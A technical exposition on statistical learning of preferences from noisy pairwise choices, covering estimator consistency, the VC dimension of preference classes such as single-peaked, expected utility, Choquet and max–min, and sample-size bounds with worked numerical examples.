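No step of this proof assumes that P has a finite VC dimension. Max–min expected utility is a good test, because Basu and Echenique show that its VC dimension is infinite when there are three or more states of the world. In this theory, a person considers a set C of probability distributions over the states and values each bet at its lowest expected payoff:

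U(x) = min over p in C of p·x.

Suppose an election has three candidates, and a person considers the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and all their mixtures. A bet that pays $1 if the first candidate wins is worth $0.30 to this person, and one that pays $1 if the third wins is worth $0.20. But a bet that pays $1 if either of them wins is worth $0.70, because the probability that one of them wins is 0.7 under all of these distributions.

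Let the options be all bets that pay between 0 and 1 in each of d ≥ 3 states, and let λ have a density that is positive everywhere. We check the conditions in turn.

**The options.** The bets form a cube that includes its edges, so X is separable, locally compact and completely metrizable.

**Local strictness.** If x ≽ y, we can mix a small share ε of a sure payment of 1 into x and the same share of a sure payment of 0 into y. The first mixture is worth (1 − ε)U(x) + ε and the second (1 − ε)U(y), so the first is better by at least ε. The mixtures approach x and y as ε shrinks.

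The closed, convex sets C of probability distributions over d states form a compact space under the Hausdorff distance. If two such sets are within h of each other, the utilities of any bet under the two sets differ by at most h√d. The utility function therefore depends continuously on C, so the set of utility functions is also compact. All the preferences are locally strict, so Border and Segal's theorem implies that P is closed.

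Adding the same amount to a bet's payoff in every state raises the bet's value by that amount. So when λ has a density, a random pair of bets is tied with probability zero, as with baskets of goods.

**Full support.** This holds because the density is positive everywhere.

The estimator is therefore consistent for max–min preferences if the person chooses the better bet more than half the time. A theorem in *Recovering Utility*, by Chambers and colleagues, supports this conclusion. It establishes convergence for utility functions that have a common bound on their steepness and assign the value c to a sure payment of c. Max–min utilities on the cube meet both requirements. The theorem also assumes that q exceeds one half by a fixed margin. It requires a finite VC dimension only for its rate of convergence.

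Basu and Echenique conclude that max–min expected utility is not learnable, but this does not contradict the consistency theorem. Their definition of learnability requires a single sample size that works for every full-support distribution of questions. For any n, there is a list of far more than n pairs on which every pattern of answers fits some max–min preference. If a distribution puts almost all its probability close to these pairs, the analyst can only guess the preference on most of them after n answers. This distribution changes with n, whereas the consistency theorem fixes the distribution λ first and then lets n grow.

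For a fixed λ, the proof by finite covers gives a single sample size that works for every max–min preference, if there is a fixed margin. This sample size depends on how many balls the cover needs, and therefore on λ, so an analyst who doesn't know how the questions arise cannot calculate it.

### When the class omits the true preference

If the true preference is not in P, the formula for excess disagreement still holds, as do continuity, compactness and uniform convergence. The estimate therefore converges to the preference in P with the lowest expected disagreement, if there is only one. This preference minimises the total weight of the pairs on which it reverses the person's ranking, where each pair is weighted by 2q − 1 and by how often the analyst asks about it. The limit thus depends on λ and on which choices the person makes most reliably.

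Suppose a person's ideal sweetness is 0.6 and their error rate is constant, but the analyst considers only two preferences, "sweeter is always better" and "less sweet is always better". If the analyst draws drinks uniformly, the first preference reverses the person's ranking on 32% of pairs and the second on 68%, so the estimate converges to "sweeter is always better". If the analyst instead draws 90% of the drinks uniformly from those with sweetness above 0.5 and the rest uniformly from those below, the first preference reverses the person's ranking on 78% of pairs, and the estimate converges to "less sweet is always better". If the ideal were exactly 0.5 and the draws uniform, the two preferences would tie in expectation, and the estimate would keep switching between them.

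More realistically, an analyst might fit ordinary expected utility, with a single probability of rain, to a person with max–min preferences. Suppose the person considers every probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.6. They value a bet that pays more in the rain as if this probability were 0.3, and a bet that pays more in dry weather as if it were 0.6. The estimated probability therefore converges to a value close to 0.3 if almost all the bets pay more in the rain, and close to 0.6 if almost all pay more in dry weather. Each estimate predicts choices well between bets of the kind most common in its data, but neither describes the person's beliefs.

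### What consistency leaves open

Consistency does not imply any particular rate of convergence. In the drinks example, let m be the distance between the person's ideal and the midpoint of the two drinks, and suppose

q = ½ + exp(−1/m).

This person chooses the better drink 63.5% of the time when m is 0.5, but only 50.005% of the time when m is 0.1. The general assumption still holds, so the estimate converges. But a candidate whose ideal is wrong by η has an excess disagreement of roughly exp(−1/η), while sampling noise shrinks only like 1/√n. The analyst therefore needs roughly exp(2/η) choices to reduce the error to η, and halving the error requires roughly squaring the sample size.

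Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, study rules that minimise the number of wrong predictions, as the Kemeny-minimising estimator does. For a fixed data distribution, they show that the expected excess error falls exponentially if the class is finite. If the class is infinite but has a finite VC dimension, the error eventually falls faster than 1/√n, though how soon depends on the distribution. If the VC dimension is infinite, the error can fall arbitrarily slowly. Their examples of slow convergence place the questions on specially constructed sequences of separate points, so they do not show that max–min estimates converge this slowly when λ has a density.

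Consistency also does not provide a confidence set, a set of preferences that contains the true one with, say, 95% probability. Suppose we knew a number ε such that, with probability 95%, dₙ is within ε of D for every candidate. The candidates whose share of contradicted choices, dₙ, is within 2ε of the minimum would then form a confidence set. The consistency theorem implies that ε shrinks to zero as n grows, but it does not give the size of ε after, for example, 500 choices.

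An estimate can stop changing while it is still wrong, so stability alone is not a good reason to stop asking questions. After 10,000 choices, another 100 can change any candidate's share of contradicted choices by at most one percentage point, so the same candidate may keep the lowest share simply because the new data carry little weight. With the strong law of large numbers, the proof by finite covers gives a slightly stronger result than the theorem. With probability 1, there is some sample size after which the estimate always stays within η of the true preference. But the analyst cannot tell from the theorem whether the sample has reached that size.

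## The VC dimension of classes of preferences

The number of choices the analyst needs depends on how easily the preferences in P can fit an arbitrary set of answers. The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced in 1971.

### Shattering

A classifier sorts items into two groups. Chambers and colleagues point out that a preference does the same with pairs of options. It labels the pair (x, y) 1 if x ≽ y and 0 if y ≻ x. A list of n pairs has 2^n possible patterns of labels.

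A class P of preferences shatters a list of pairs if, for every way of labelling the pairs, some preference in P agrees with all the labels. The VC dimension of P is the length of the longest list that P shatters, or infinity if P shatters lists of every length. For the dimension to be at least n, P needs to shatter only one list of n pairs, so P may shatter some list of nine pairs and still fail to shatter many lists of three.

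Basu and Echenique interpret the definition with a story. A theorist reports an experiment that supports her theory, and a journal editor suspects that she chose the questions so that the theory could not fail. He is right if the theory shatters her list of questions, because it would then have fitted any answers. The VC dimension is therefore the size of the largest experiment that could never refute the theory. In any larger experiment, at least one pattern of answers would refute it.

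### Rankings of a finite list

Ailon (2018) notes in *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* that the strict rankings of m films have VC dimension m − 1. To see why, we can draw each film as a dot and each question as a line between two dots. We can connect all the dots with m − 1 lines without closing a loop, forming a spanning tree. Without a loop, the answers cannot form a cycle, so some ranking agrees with all of them. For example, if we compare one film with each of the others, then whatever the answers, we can rank the films that beat it above it and the rest below.

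With m questions about m films, the lines joining the compared pairs must form a loop (asking about the same pair twice counts as a loop). If the answers run around the loop, as in a over b, b over c and c over a, no ranking fits them. So the rankings cannot shatter any list of m pairs, and for ten films the VC dimension is 9. Counting the rankings gives a weaker bound. To shatter n pairs we need at least 2^n rankings, and ten films have 3,628,800, so n can be at most 21.

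An experiment with more questions than the VC dimension can still be a weak test. Suppose the theorist arranges the ten films in a circle and asks people to compare each film with the next. Only 2 of the 1,024 possible patterns of answers are cycles, which no ranking fits, so answers chosen by coin toss would fit some ranking 99.8% of the time. If she asked about all 45 pairs, such answers would fit a ranking about once in 9.7 million attempts.

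With infinitely many options, the theorist can ask about any number of pairs without using an option twice. Whatever the answers, some complete and transitive preference fits them all, so the class of all such preferences over the real numbers has infinite VC dimension.

### Preferences on a line

In the earlier example, people prefer whichever drink is closer to their ideal sweetness. This class shatters any pair of different drinks whose midpoint lies strictly between 0 and 1, because the ideal may lie on either side of the midpoint. But two midpoints divide the line into at most three intervals, so two questions allow at most three of the four patterns of answers. For example, nobody in the class chooses both 0.3 over 0.5 and 0.8 over 0.6, because their ideal would have to be at most 0.4 and at least 0.7. The VC dimension is therefore 1, and ten questions allow at most 11 of the 1,024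 patterns.

If drinks also differ in acidity, each ideal is a point in a plane, and each question divides the plane along a straight line. Two lines can make four regions, but three lines make at most seven, fewer than the eight possible patterns of answers to three questions, so the VC dimension is 2.

These preferences are symmetric, so a drink that is 0.1 too sweet is exactly as good as one that is 0.1 not sweet enough. Single-peaked preferences need not be symmetric, because utility can rise to the peak at one rate and fall from it at another. The class of single-peaked preferences has infinite VC dimension, although Basu and Echenique give it as an example of a class with finite VC dimension. For a pair with x₁ < y₁, they infer from a choice of x₁ that the peak lies to the left of x₁. The choice only implies that the peak lies to the left of y₁, so it may lie between the two.

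To shatter a list of any length, we can use nested pairs, with

x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ < peak < yₙ < … < y₂ < y₁.

Give the options in pair i the utilities 2i − 1 and 2i, with the higher number for whichever option the person chose. Both numbers are higher than those of any pair further out, so utility rises towards the peak from both sides. Give the peak itself the utility 2n + 1 and join the points with straight lines. Suppose, for example, that a person chooses 0.1 over 0.9, 0.8 over 0.2, 0.3 over 0.7 and 0.6 over 0.4. These utilities fit all four choices:

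| Sweetness | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The construction works for every pattern of answers, even if the analyst knows that the peak is at 0.5.

Yet two well-chosen questions can refute single-peakedness. If a person strictly prefers both 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.5, their utility has a valley, which no single-peaked preference allows. So a theory with infinite VC dimension can be easy to refute. The editor has to judge the experiment by which questions the theorist asked, not by how many.

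### Expected utility

For expected utility over lotteries with d prizes, the VC dimension is d − 1. Let zᵢ be the vector of the first lottery's probabilities minus the second's in question i. A person with utilities v finds the first lottery at least as good if v·zᵢ ≥ 0. The entries of each zᵢ sum to zero, so these vectors lie in a space of d − 1 dimensions. If we choose d − 1 questions whose vectors zᵢ are linearly independent, we can find a v that gives the products v·zᵢ any signs we like, so the class shatters this set of questions.

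Any d such lists are linearly dependent, so there are numbers cᵢ, at least one of them positive, with Σ cᵢzᵢ = 0. If v·zᵢ were negative whenever cᵢ is positive, and v·zᵢ ≥ 0 otherwise, then Σ cᵢ(v·zᵢ) would be negative, but it must equal zero. No expected-utility preference fits this pattern, so the class does not shatter any list of d pairs. Chambers and colleagues use the looser bound d + 1, which is enough for their rate of convergence.

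Extra assumptions can lower the dimension. If the prizes are $0, $50 and $100 and everyone prefers more money, only the utility of $50 relative to the other two is unknown. Each answer shows whether that utility lies above or below some threshold, so the dimension falls from 2 to 1.

Basu and Echenique study a different setting, in which a bet's payoff depends on which of s states of the world occurs. The person is risk-neutral, and the analyst wants to learn the probabilities that the person assigns to the states. Their theorem states that expected utility has VC dimension s, but the two-state case shows that this is one too high. Suppose the states are rain and dry weather, and the person assigns probability p to rain. For each question that can get either answer, the answer depends on whether p is above or below some threshold. Two thresholds divide the range from 0 to 1 into at most three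 intervals, so two questions cannot produce all four patterns of answers, and the dimension is 1 rather than 2.

The mistake is in the proof of the lower bound. For each state, Basu and Echenique compare a bet that pays $1 in that state with a sure payment of $1/s. To turn down all s bets, a person would have to give every state a probability below 1/s, but the probabilities must sum to 1. If we leave out one bet, a person can accept or turn down the other s − 1 in any combination, because the omitted state can take up whatever probability is left over.

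No list of s questions can be shattered. Let fᵢ be the vector of the first bet's payoffs minus the second's in question i. If these vectors are linearly dependent, the argument for lotteries applies. If they are independent, we can write a sure payment of $1 as Σ cᵢfᵢ. A person whose expected value of fᵢ is negative when cᵢ is positive, and zero or more otherwise, would value a sure dollar at zero or less, which is impossible. The exact dimension is therefore s − 1. It still grows linearly with the number of states, which is the theorem's main point about expected utility.

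### Choquet and max–min expected utility

One bet loses $1 if it rains and wins $2 if it stays dry, and another has the payoffs reversed. Together they pay $1 in any weather, so someone with a single probability of rain must value at least one of them above zero. Someone with max–min preferences values each bet at its lowest expected payoff over a range of probabilities. If that range is 0.2 to 0.8, each bet is worth −$0.40 to them, and they turn down both. Other ranges produce the other three patterns of accepting and rejecting, so max–min preferences shatter the two questions of whether to take each bet. Basu and Echenique prove that, with two states, max–min preferences shatter no list of three questions.

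Choquet expected utility also allows for such caution. It gives each event a weight between 0 and 1, called its capacity. An event has at least as much capacity as any event it contains, but capacities need not add up as probabilities do. Suppose an election has ten candidates, and a bet on a group of five wins $0.50 if one of them is elected and loses $0.50 otherwise. The bet's Choquet value is the group's capacity minus one half, so the person accepts it if the capacity is at least one half.

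There are 252 groups of five, and none contains another. We can therefore give each one a capacity of ½ or ⅓, whichever matches the answers, if we give every smaller group a capacity of 0 and every larger one a capacity of 1. The class therefore shatters the set of 252 questions. In general, the VC dimension is at least the number of ways to choose half of the states, and Basu and Echenique also give an upper bound of 2^s + 1, where s is the number of states.

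| States | Expected utility | Choquet, at least | Choquet, at most | Max–min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 | infinite |
| 10 | 9 | 252 | 1,025 | infinite |
| 20 | 19 | 184,756 | 1,048,577 | infinite |

To show that the dimension of max–min expected utility is infinite, Basu and Echenique choose bets along a curve. Here is a version with explicit numbers. For each r between 0 and 1, let bet r pay r in state 1 and 1 − r² in state 2, and lose r − r² in state 3. The person can accept it or refuse it and get nothing. Now choose a number t between 0 and 1 and a small ε > 0, and give the three states probabilities proportional to

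(1 − t)² − ε, t² − ε and 1 + t² − ε.

Under these probabilities, the expected payoff of bet r is proportional to (r − t)² − ε, so on average the bet with r = t loses money and every bet with r far enough from t makes money.

Suppose the theorist offers the nine bets with r = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, and let ε = 0.005. If the person refuses the bets at 0.2 and 0.7 and accepts the rest, we can explain this by supposing that they consider the probabilities for t = 0.2, those for t = 0.7, and all mixtures of the two. Each refused bet loses on average under one of these distributions, and each accepted bet wins on average under all of them. If the person accepts all nine bets, they could be certain of state 2. Since we can place as many bets as we like between 0 and 1 and make ε as small as we need, max–min preferences shatter lists of every length.

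The class is so flexible because each refusal may need its own probability distribution. Basu and Echenique note that the dimension becomes finite if we limit the number of extreme points of the set of distributions that a person considers.

### Why counting parameters is not enough

In these examples, the VC dimension of expected utility equals the number of free parameters, but this is not true of every class. Exponential discounting has one parameter, the factor δ by which a person multiplies the value of a payment for each year of delay. Suppose an analyst asks two questions:

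1. Would you rather have $5 today or $10 in a year?
2. Would you accept a project that costs $3 today, pays $16 in a year and costs $16 in two years?

The person waits for the $10 if δ is above 0.5. They accept the project if −3 + 16δ − 16δ² is positive, which is true for δ between 0.25 and 0.75. Setting δ to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 produces all four patterns of answers to these two choices, so the VC dimension is at least 2.

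With T periods, each answer depends on the sign of a polynomial in δ of degree at most T − 1, which can change at most T − 1 times. As δ goes from 0 to 1, the answers to n questions therefore go through at most n(T − 1) + 1 patterns. Shattering the list requires at least 2^n patterns, so with 12 periods n can be at most 6. Chase and Prasad (2018), in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, prove that the dimension grows like the base-2 logarithm of T. It grows at the same rate for quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which has a second parameter for an extra discount on everything after the first period. Chase and Prasad also show that the dimension is between T − 1 and T + 1 if every period has its own weight and the weights only have to decrease over time. The argument for expected utility narrows this to T − 1, or 11 for 12 periods.

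*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) has a similar result about a planner who ranks policies by a weighted power mean of d people's utilities. If only the exponent is unknown, the VC dimension is below 2(log₂ d + 1). If the weights are also unknown, the bound rises to 8(d log₂ d + 1). For 16 people, the bounds are 10 and 520.

A class with one parameter can even have infinite VC dimension. In a standard example, the utility of a number x is sin(ωx), and ω is the only parameter. Suppose the analyst asks a person to compare 0 with each of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. For any pattern of answers, there is an ω that fits. For instance, ω = 101π fits a person who prefers 0.1 and 0.001 to 0, but 0 to 0.01. Few economists would propose this utility function, but it shows that the number of parameters does not limit how many patterns a class can fit.

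### Learning from error-free choices

The VC dimension also determines how many error-free choices an analyst needs to predict new ones. Basu and Echenique call a class learnable if there is a rule for picking a preference such that, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1 (δ is now a probability of failure, not a discount factor), there is a sample size beyond which the chosen preference has probability below δ of mispredicting more than a share ε of new choices. The same sample size must work for every true preference in the class and every full-support distribution of questions. Here ε bounds the share of wrong predictions, not the distance between the estimate and the true preference.

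In 1989 Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved that, apart from a technical condition, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension V is finite. The best learning rule needs a number of choices of the order of

(V + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Basu and Echenique state this figure for every learning rule. Chase and Prasad state it only for the best rule, following a 2016 result by Steve Hanneke. For any rule that returns a preference consistent with all the choices, Chase and Prasad give a bound in which V is multiplied by ln(1/ε).

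A finite class shows why such bounds hold. A candidate that mispredicts more than a share ε of choices agrees with n independent choices with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below exp(−εn). The chance that at least one such candidate agrees with all n choices is therefore at most the number of candidates times exp(−εn). For the rankings of ten films, with ε and δ both 5%, 363 choices are enough to keep this chance below δ.

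Many candidates in an infinite class give the same answers on any finite list of questions, so it is enough to count the different patterns of answers. By Sauer's lemma, a class with VC dimension V produces at most (en/V)^V patterns on n pairs when n is at least V. This bound grows only as a power of n, while the chance that the data fail to rule out a bad candidate falls exponentially.

The analyst cannot do much better, because knowing the answers to some questions in a shattered list does not help to predict the others. Suppose one of V shattered pairs comes up almost every time, and the other V − 1 share a probability of 4ε. After fewer than (V − 1)/(8ε) choices, we expect at least half of the rare pairs not to have come up. The analyst can only guess the preference on those pairs and will get about half of them wrong, which gives an error rate of about ε.

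The number of choices needed can differ greatly between theories. With 20 states and ε and δ both 5%, the formula gives 440 choices for expected utility and at least 3.7 million for Choquet expected utility, ignoring constants.

### One sampling distribution or all of them

An analyst who knows the distribution of the questions has an easier problem. In 1991 Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai proved that a class is learnable under a known distribution exactly when, for every ε, it has a finite cover, which is a finite list of candidates such that every preference in the class disagrees with some candidate on at most a share ε of random pairs. The analyst can then pick the candidate that contradicts the fewest choices. This works even when the VC dimension is infinite, and the sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The consistency of the Kemeny-minimising estimator for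 max–min preferences also depends on a finite cover.

Single-peaked preferences have small enough covers if the analyst draws the two drinks independently and uniformly. Suppose a person prefers x to a sweeter drink y. They will still prefer x if we make y sweeter, or if we make x sweeter but keep it less sweet than y. So if we plot each pair as a point (x, y) with x < y, the pairs in which the person prefers the less sweet drink lie above and to the right of a descending curve.

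Dividing the range of sweetness into 100 equal intervals cuts the triangle of possible pairs into small cells. The curve passes through at most 100 cells, and these contain less than 2% of random pairs. We can approximate the curve by a staircase along the edges of the cells. Each staircase runs from the corner (0, 1) to the diagonal in 100 steps, each going right or down, so there are 2^100 staircases. The natural logarithm of this number is only about 69. In general, the logarithm grows like 1/ε, so the number of error-free choices the analyst needs grows roughly like 1/ε².

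The nested pairs that gave this class its infinite VC dimension lie on a descending line. An analyst who only asked about pairs of the form {x, 1 − x} could not learn the preference even on those pairs, because the answer for one pair gives no information about the answers for the others. PAC learning allows such a distribution of questions, but Chambers and colleagues rule it out by drawing the two options independently. The bound for uniform draws also holds for independent draws from any continuous λ, because replacing each drink's sweetness by its percentile in λ does not change which preferences are single-peaked.

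### Larger menus and budgets

In 2003 Gil Kalai studied the learnability of choices from menus that may have more than two options, using a version of the VC dimension called the P-dimension. The P-dimension of a class of choice functions is the largest number of menus, each with one option marked, such that for every subset of these menus, some choice function in the class picks the marked option in exactly that subset. Basu and Echenique prove that if the menus have a limited size, a class of preferences has a finite VC dimension exactly when its choice functions have a finite P-dimension. This might not hold for arbitrarily large menus, because one choice from a menu of 50 options reveals 49 comparisons.

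Consumer demand requires a different measure, because the data are quantities rather than yes-or-no answers. In 2006, Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra adapted the fat-shattering dimension, a version of the VC dimension for functions with numerical values. *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2024) restates their main result, which is that an analyst who knows a limit on how fast purchases change with income can learn a person's demand under any distribution of prices, with a number of observations that grows only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. The paper adds that the analyst need not know the limit if prices are uniformly distributed, which is another case where fixing the distribution makes learning easier.

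*Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (2012) calls the fat-shattering dimension "cumbersome" for this problem and asks whether something closer to the VC dimension would work. For linear utility over n goods, its algorithm needed about n²/ε observations, while the best known lower bound was proportional to n. In 2014 Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues reduced this number to about n/ε observations and showed that it is nearly optimal.

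## How many choices are needed

Consistency guarantees that the estimate will eventually be close to the true preference, but an analyst who is planning an experiment needs a sample size. Chambers and colleagues derive one for classes with a finite VC dimension V. If the conditions for consistency hold, the number of choices that guarantees an error below η with probability at least 1 − δ satisfies

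N(η, δ) = O( r(η)⁻² ln(1/δ) ).

The O means that, as η and δ shrink, N is at most this expression times a constant that depends on V. The separation r(η) is the smallest excess disagreement of any candidate at distance η or more from the true preference, taken over all possible true preferences in P.

### Proof of the bound

As before, dₙ(≽) is the share of the n recorded choices that contradict the candidate ≽, and D(≽) is its expected value. Let Z be the largest amount by which dₙ exceeds D for any candidate in P, and Y the largest amount by which dₙ falls short of D.

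The first step bounds the average size of Z and Y. For a single candidate, dₙ typically differs from D by something of the order of 1/√n. The largest difference over a whole class can be much bigger, but a finite VC dimension limits how many different patterns of answers the candidates can produce. A standard textbook result then gives an average of at most

72 √(V ln(4e²) / n),

where ln(4e²) is about 3.4. This result requires a minimum sample size of at most about 390V, which is far below the sample sizes that follow.

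The second step shows that Z and Y are rarely much above their averages. Changing one recorded choice changes every candidate's share, and therefore Z, by at most 1/n. By the bounded differences inequality, a generalisation of Hoeffding's, Z exceeds its average by more than t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). The same bound holds for Y. Setting the sum of the two bounds equal to δ gives t = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

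Let ε be the bound on the average plus t. With probability at least 1 − δ, neither Z nor Y exceeds ε, and then the estimate ≽ₙ satisfies

D(≽ₙ) ≤ dₙ(≽ₙ) + ε ≤ dₙ(≽*) + ε ≤ D(≽*) + 2ε.

The middle inequality holds because the estimate has the lowest share of contradicted choices. The estimate's excess disagreement is therefore at most 2ε. If 2ε is below r(η), the estimate must lie within η of the true preference. Solving for n gives, apart from the minimum sample size,

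N(η, δ) ≤ r(η)⁻² × [144√(V ln(4e²)) + √(2 ln(2/δ))]².

The proof compares shares of contradicted choices, so we can use the full excess disagreement for r. Chambers and colleagues' r is half as large because of their measure μ, and using it would make the bound four times as large.

The bound is useful only if r(η) is positive, and the general assumption about mistakes does not ensure this. For example, r(η) is zero if people's choices on every pair of drinks get arbitrarily close to a coin toss as their ideal sweetness falls towards ¼. No sample size is then large enough for everyone, as with a single repeated question.

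### An ideal point in numbers

Suppose a person's ideal sweetness lies between ¼ and ¾, the analyst draws the sweetness of both drinks uniformly from 0 to 1, and the person picks the better drink 75% of the time. The analyst wants to estimate the ideal to within 0.05 with 95% probability.

This class has VC dimension 1. As before, two people disagree about a pair of drinks when its midpoint lies between their ideals. The density of the midpoint m is 4m up to ½ and 4(1 − m) after that, so it is at least 1 everywhere between ¼ and ¾. Two people whose ideals are 0.05 apart therefore disagree on at least 5% of pairs. Since 2q − 1 is 0.5, r(0.05) is at least 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the bound is

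(265 + 2.7)² / 0.025² ≈ 115 million choices.

A person who answered one question per second without a break would need more than three and a half years. Almost all of the bound comes from the first term in the brackets, which depends on V. Reducing the chance of failure from 5% to 0.1% would raise it by less than 1%.

The person in this example has a fixed margin over a coin toss, and better bounds exist for this case. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, write h for the smallest value of 2q − 1, which is ½ here. They prove that the estimator's average excess disagreement is at most

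κ × (V / nh) × (1 + ln(nh²/V))

when h is above √(V/n), where κ is a constant that does not depend on the problem. They do not give its value. If it were 1, this expression would fall to 0.025 after about 460 choices. The bound concerns an average, not a 95% guarantee, so it only suggests that the analyst needs hundreds of choices and not millions.

The improvement comes from comparing candidates with each other. The general proof allows the true preference's share of contradicted choices to be too high by ε while a competitor's is too low by ε, as if the two errors were unrelated. But two candidates with nearly the same ideal rank most pairs the same way. On those pairs, any mistaken choice adds equally to both candidates' counts of contradicted choices, so it cannot affect which count is lower.

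For ideal points, we can turn this idea into an exact guarantee. Let t be the true ideal, and order the questions whose midpoints lie above t from lowest midpoint to highest. A running score starts at zero, adding 1 for each correct choice and subtracting 1 for each mistake. For a candidate with a higher ideal s, the score at s is the number of choices the candidate contradicts minus the number the true preference contradicts. The estimate can be too high by 0.05 or more only if the score is zero or below at some point once it has counted all K questions with midpoints between t and t + 0.05.

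If the person is right 75% of the time, a positive score of j later falls to zero with probability at most 3^(−j), which is less than 3^(−j/2). The average value of 3^(−score/2) after K questions is

(0.75/√3 + 0.25√3)^K ≈ 0.866^K,

so this is also a bound on the chance of an estimate that is too high. Each question has a probability of at least 5% of being one of the K, which gives a bound of (1 − 0.05 × 0.134)^n after n choices. Doubling this allows for estimates that are too low. The total falls below 5% at n = 549, about 200,000 times fewer choices than the theorem's bound.

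No method could do very much better. Suppose two people have ideals of 0.25 and 0.35. No estimate is less than 0.05 from both, so an analyst who meets the target must be able to tell them apart. They disagree on only 12% of pairs, so we expect fewer than ten of 80 choices to help distinguish them. With so few, even the best rule would pick the wrong person more than 5% of the time.

### Ranking ten items

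For a finite list of options, the earlier argument based on majorities gives a sample size directly. With ten items, a person who is right 75% of the time and t questions about each pair, the chance that any majority is wrong or tied is at most

45 × exp(−2 × 0.25² × t).

This falls below 5% when t is 55, for a total of 2,475 comparisons. At ten seconds each, they would take almost seven hours.

The exact binomial distribution gives a smaller number than Hoeffding's inequality. With 33 comparisons per pair, or 1,485 in total, a given majority is wrong with probability 0.00095, so the chance that any of the 45 is wrong is at most 4.3%. If the analyst asks about every pair equally often, at least 23 comparisons per pair are necessary. The estimate is wrong whenever the majority is wrong for two adjacent items in the true ranking, because swapping them reduces the disagreement count. There are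 nine such pairs, and with fewer than 23 comparisons each, the chance of at least one wrong majority is above 5%.

The proof's bound on Z and Y still applies to finite lists, although the theorem does not cover them. The VC dimension is 9, and swapping two neighbours changes the ranking of one of the 45 pairs, so the separation is 0.5/45, or about 0.011. With randomly drawn pairs, the formula gives about 5.2 billion comparisons. An analyst who chooses each question based on earlier answers can often use fewer.

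### Expected utility

For expected utility, Chambers and colleagues let the error rate depend on how close two lotteries are in utility. They assume that there are constants C > 0 and k such that, whenever p ≻ p′,

q(≽; p, p′) ≥ ½ + C |u·p − u·p′|^k,

where u is the person's utility vector, rescaled as before to have length 1. If k = 0, the better lottery has a fixed margin. If k = 1, the margin may shrink in proportion to the difference in utility, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model for lotteries that are nearly as good as each other. A larger k allows choices to be closer to a coin toss near indifference.

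They measure the error by the distance between the estimated and true utility vectors. If the analyst draws lotteries over d prizes uniformly, their result is

N(η, δ) = O( η^(−[8(d − 1) + 4k]) ln(1/δ) ).

With three prizes and k = 1, the exponent is 20, so halving the error would multiply the bound by about a million. With ten prizes the exponent is 76, and halving the error would multiply the bound by more than 10²².

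These exponents come from a cautious step in the proof. For any two people whose utility vectors are a distance η apart, Chambers and colleagues find two small balls of lotteries such that one person prefers everything in the first ball to everything in the second, and the other person has the opposite preference. Each ball has radius η²/(10d) and lies in d − 1 dimensions, so its volume is proportional to its radius to the power d − 1, and the chance of drawing one lottery from each ball is of order η^(4(d − 1)). The utility difference between the balls is only guaranteed to be at least η²/(4d), which contributes another factor of η^(2k). Chambers and colleagues then square the product. The step is cautious because it ignores the many pairs outside these balls on which the two people also disagree.

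We can count all of them using the angle between the utility vectors. Let u and v be the two vectors, and let z = p − p′ be the difference between two lotteries. The first person prefers p if u·z is positive, and the second does if v·z is positive. They therefore disagree when z lies in one of the two opposite wedges between the boundaries u·z = 0 and v·z = 0. Each wedge has angle θ, the angle between u and v. Since both vectors have length 1, the distance between them is 2 sin(θ/2), so vectors at least η apart have an angle of at least η between them.

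When the lotteries are uniform, z has a positive density near zero, so the chance of landing in the wedge is at least a constant times θ. Inside the wedge, |u·z| is proportional to the sine of z's angle from the first boundary, which runs from 0 to θ. Averaging the k-th power of this over the wedge gives a further factor of θ^k. Hence r(η) is at least a constant times η^(k + 1), and it is exactly of this order if people make as many mistakes as the assumption allows. The same theorem now gives

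N(η, δ) = O( η^(−2(k + 1)) ln(1/δ) ).

For k = 1 the exponent is 4 instead of 20 and no longer rises with the number of prizes, although the constant still depends on d. This argument applies to three or more prizes. With two prizes there are only two possible preferences, one favouring each prize, so there are no wrong preferences close to the true one to rule out.

Suppose the prizes are $0, $50 and $100, the person picks the better lottery 75% of the time, and the analyst wants an error below 0.05 with probability 95%. For a risk-neutral person, $50 for certain is as good as a 50% chance of $100. An error of 0.05 in the utility vector would change that 50% to about 54%. If lotteries are drawn uniformly from a triangle, two people whose utility vectors are 0.05 apart disagree on at least 1.4% of pairs, which gives a separation of at least 0.0072. With this separation and a VC dimension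 of 2, the theorem's bound is about 2.7 billion choices. The two small balls in the published proof would give a separation of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ and a bound of about 3.5 × 10³⁵ choices.

Both figures are far too high. With three prizes, the utility vectors form a circle. We can keep the same running score as for ideal points while going round the circle in either direction from the true vector, which shows that about 1,900 choices are enough.

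### The cube-root rate

Kim and Pollard (1990), in *Cube Root Asymptotics*, proved that the error of Manski's maximum score estimator typically shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of choices, so making the error ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many choices. *A Massive Data Framework for M-Estimators with Cubic-Rate* (2016) lists the main conditions: the random errors have a median of zero, and the attributes and their direction both have smooth, bounded densities.

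The rate follows from comparing the true preference with a nearby candidate when k = 1. Suppose the candidate is wrong by η. It ranks a share of pairs proportional to η in the wrong order, and on these pairs the person's choices are only slightly better than a coin toss, by an amount that is also proportional to η. The candidate's excess disagreement is therefore of order η². The noise in the comparison comes only from the pairs on which the two differ, so its standard deviation is of order √(η/n). The candidate has a good chance of winning only if

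√(η/n) is at least of the order of η²,

which means that η is at most of the order of n^(−1/3). Candidates that are further away are much less likely to win, because excess disagreement grows faster with distance than the noise does.

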